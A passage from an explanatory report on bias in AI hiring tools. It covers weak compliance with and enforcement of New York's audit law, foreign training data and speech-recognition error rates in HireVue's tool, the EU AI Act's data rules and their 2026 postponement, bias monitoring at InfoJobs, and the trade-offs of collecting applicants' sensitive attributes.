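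Studies of the law have found little visible compliance. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall within the law's scope, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published report ignored the law or had no duty to publish one.

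Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. The law didn't clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, and auditors had trouble getting data.

Enforcement was also weak. In a 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

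### Tools built on data from other countries

An employer that buys a tool from abroad may not know whether the training data includes people like its own applicants. Sheard interviewed 23 people in Australia from March 2022 to March 2023, including 18 recruiters, 13 of whom had used AI hiring tools. All the assessment tools participants used were off-the-shelf products, though some employers adapted them with data on their own staff. One recruiter described using data on the employer's 50 best-performing graduates, a sample in which a group that made up 4% would be only two people.

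Only one participant raised the question of who was in the vendor data that a tool compared candidates with, and whether those people were Australian. Two had asked vendors whether their tools disadvantaged candidates with accents. The vendors assured them this was not a problem but offered no evidence.

Sheard also examined a statement that HireVue published in 2022. HireVue trained its scoring model on human ratings of interviews, and the statement gives the origins of the job applicants in that data.

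| Region | Share of applicants |
|---|---|
| North America | 78% |
| Europe | 9% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 6% |
| Asia | 5% |

The breakdown by ethnicity had no category for Australia's First Nations peoples. Sheard concludes that the tool is likely to be inaccurate for many people in countries underrepresented in the data, but the shares alone don't establish this. HireVue reported about 30,000 rated interviews, so a 6% share would be about 1,800, which may or may not be enough. A direct test would compare the software's scores with human ratings of Australian candidates.

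The evidence of a problem is stronger at an earlier step, when the software converts speech to text. HireVue reported an average word error rate of less than 10% for English speakers in the United States. For non-native speakers, the rate ranged from 12% to 22% by country of origin and was highest for people from China. A rate of 22% means about 22 wrong, missing or added words for every 100 spoken. HireVue said a competing service's error rate could reach 45% for Chinese speakers. These figures don't show how much the errors change candidates' scores.

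The study found that some employers relied on vendors' assurances that they couldn't check. Sheard interviewed a small convenience sample and had no records of candidates' results, so the study can't show how often tools rejected suitable Australians.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes the *provider*, usually the company that develops a tool, responsible for the quality of the tool's data. The Act's stricter rules apply to *high-risk* systems. Friedl (2025) notes that the areas listed in Annex III include employment and the management of workers, so these rules cover many hiring tools.

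The amended text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the tool's intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people the provider intends the tool to be used on, and must take account of the geographical setting as far as the intended purpose requires. A provider can combine several datasets to meet these requirements.

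Providers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to correct them, and identify gaps in the data. They have to state their assumptions about what the data measures. For a hiring tool, these could include the assumption that managers' ratings reflect performance. If a system doesn't learn from data, the requirements apply only to the data used to test it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, providers are presumed to have met the geographical requirement if they train and test a system on data that reflects the specific setting where they intend it to be used. This presumption doesn't establish that each group is sufficiently represented. A dataset of Italian applicants could reflect the Italian labour market but contain too few disabled people.

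Article 10 does not yet bind providers of hiring tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed the date the article starts to apply to them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national systems for assessing compliance.

| Date | What applies to hiring tools |
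|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus enters into force, with wider permission to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 10 begins to apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The new requirements apply to other tools on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. A private employer could therefore keep using an older tool trained on foreign data, and its provider would not have to meet Article 10. Discrimination law would still apply to the employer's decisions.

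### What "sufficiently representative" leaves open

Article 10 sets no minimum representation ratio or number of records. It also doesn't specify which attributes a provider must check, or whether the provider should compare the data with residents, qualified workers or applicants. A "geographical setting" could be a whole country or a single local labour market.

In the earlier example of a firm with 10,000 records, the 800 records of southern women were well above the minimum count but only a third of their proportional share. Article 10 doesn't specify which measure applies, so a provider could rely on the count and a regulator on the share.

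Ceccon and colleagues argue that vague rules give developers flexibility but leave them unsure how to comply. A fixed ratio would be easier to enforce, but each group's share of the data is, on its own, a poor guide to the tool's errors. A more useful reading of "sufficiently" would require enough records to show that the tool works acceptably for each group. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as acceptable.

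Technical standards may supply some of the missing detail. If a provider follows a *harmonised standard*, a European standard the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Two relevant standards were still under development in July 2026, according to the Luxembourg government data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026).

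One of them concerns dataset quality and, according to StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, defines metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. The other concerns bias in data and models. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, lists a draft dated November 2026. The draft's scope includes bias that the provider and the employer don't want "according to their specification". This wording could give them considerable influence over what counts as bias.

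*Standardised bias?* questions how far standards bodies can resolve such matters, on grounds of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. A standard can require every provider to calculate representation in the same way. But technical expertise can't settle how large a shortfall a group should have to accept, because that is partly a political question.

### Monitoring at InfoJobs

A hiring tool can pass its tests before launch and then work differently for new applicants. Maddii's *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* reports on a 2025 panel held by FINDHR, the EU-funded project that produced the artificial CVs described earlier. FINDHR researcher Anna Gatzioura recommended testing tools before launch and monitoring them afterwards, since a tool may behave differently in a region where nobody has tested it.

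InfoJobs, a large Spanish job site, worked with FINDHR to build a dashboard that monitors indicators of exposure, diversity and bias for different categories of job. In ranking research, exposure usually means how much attention candidates are likely to get because of their position on a list. Women could make up half of a list but get little exposure if most of them appeared near the bottom. InfoJobs also built a demonstration that changes the ranking algorithm and shows how fairness adjustments affect the order of candidates.

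The company's head of AI, Anna Via, called the results highly encouraging and said staff and clients were interested. Maddii gives no measurements, so Via's comments are evidence of demand for such a tool but not evidence that it reduced discrimination.

Continuous monitoring could help with small groups because records accumulate. If ten members of a group apply each month, a dashboard would have records for 100 of them after ten months. But if the vendor changes the model halfway through, combining records from before and after the change could hide a new fault.

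### Whether to collect protected attributes

An employer can't calculate an impact ratio without knowing each applicant's group. The panel's moderator, the law professor Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, acknowledged there are good reasons not to collect some data, but said that without it people can't always tell whether discrimination is happening. The Akkodis records, for example, no longer include citizenship.

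But collecting the data creates risks for the people it is meant to protect. A leak could expose someone's disability or religion, and a prejudiced recruiter could use the information to exclude people. One recruiter told Sheard that nothing appeared to stop a user from setting screening questions that would exclude women or older candidates, though the recruiter had never tried it. Recording these attributes would make such exclusion easier.

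Applicants may also refuse to answer, which can make the measurements misleading. Suppose 100 people from an ethnic minority apply, and the tool selects 30 of the 60 who state their ethnicity and eight of the 40 who don't. The recorded selection rate is 50%, but the true rate is 38%. If the rate for the majority is 50%, the impact ratio appears to be 1 when it is 0.76.

EU law allows organisations to collect some sensitive data to check for bias, under strict conditions. Data protection law gives extra protection to *special categories* of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and region are not special categories, so employers can handle them under the ordinary rules. Until July 2026, Article 10 of the AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special categories to detect and correct bias. The omnibus moved this permission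 to a new Article 4a and extended it to employers that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The omnibus doesn't require these newly covered organisations to look for bias.

The organisation may process the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not serve the purpose. It must restrict access and reuse, apply protections such as replacing names with codes, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

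The European Commission had proposed a weaker test, requiring only that such processing be necessary. National Law Review reports that two EU data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that the test remain strict necessity. Lawmakers restored the stricter test, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's article *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Article 4a also forbids organisations to give other parties access to the sensitive data. Read literally, this would prevent employers from using Article 4a to pool applicants' ethnicity records, which they can do for a New York audit. FINDHR developed a possible workaround called *multiparty computation*, which lets organisations calculate a joint result without revealing their own data. In a simple version, each employer splits its count of selected minority applicants into random numbers that add up to the count.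 It keeps one and sends one to each of the other employers. Each employer then publishes only the sum of the numbers it holds, and these sums add up to the total for all employers. Asia Biega, a FINDHR researcher, told the panel that the method is clear in theory but difficult to put into practice.

Such methods would be most useful for very small groups. If a firm has only two disabled applicants, colleagues might recognise them even in a table without names, and an auditor could learn almost nothing about the tool from two results. Combining the counts from a hundred similar firms could give a useful estimate while making individuals much harder to identify.
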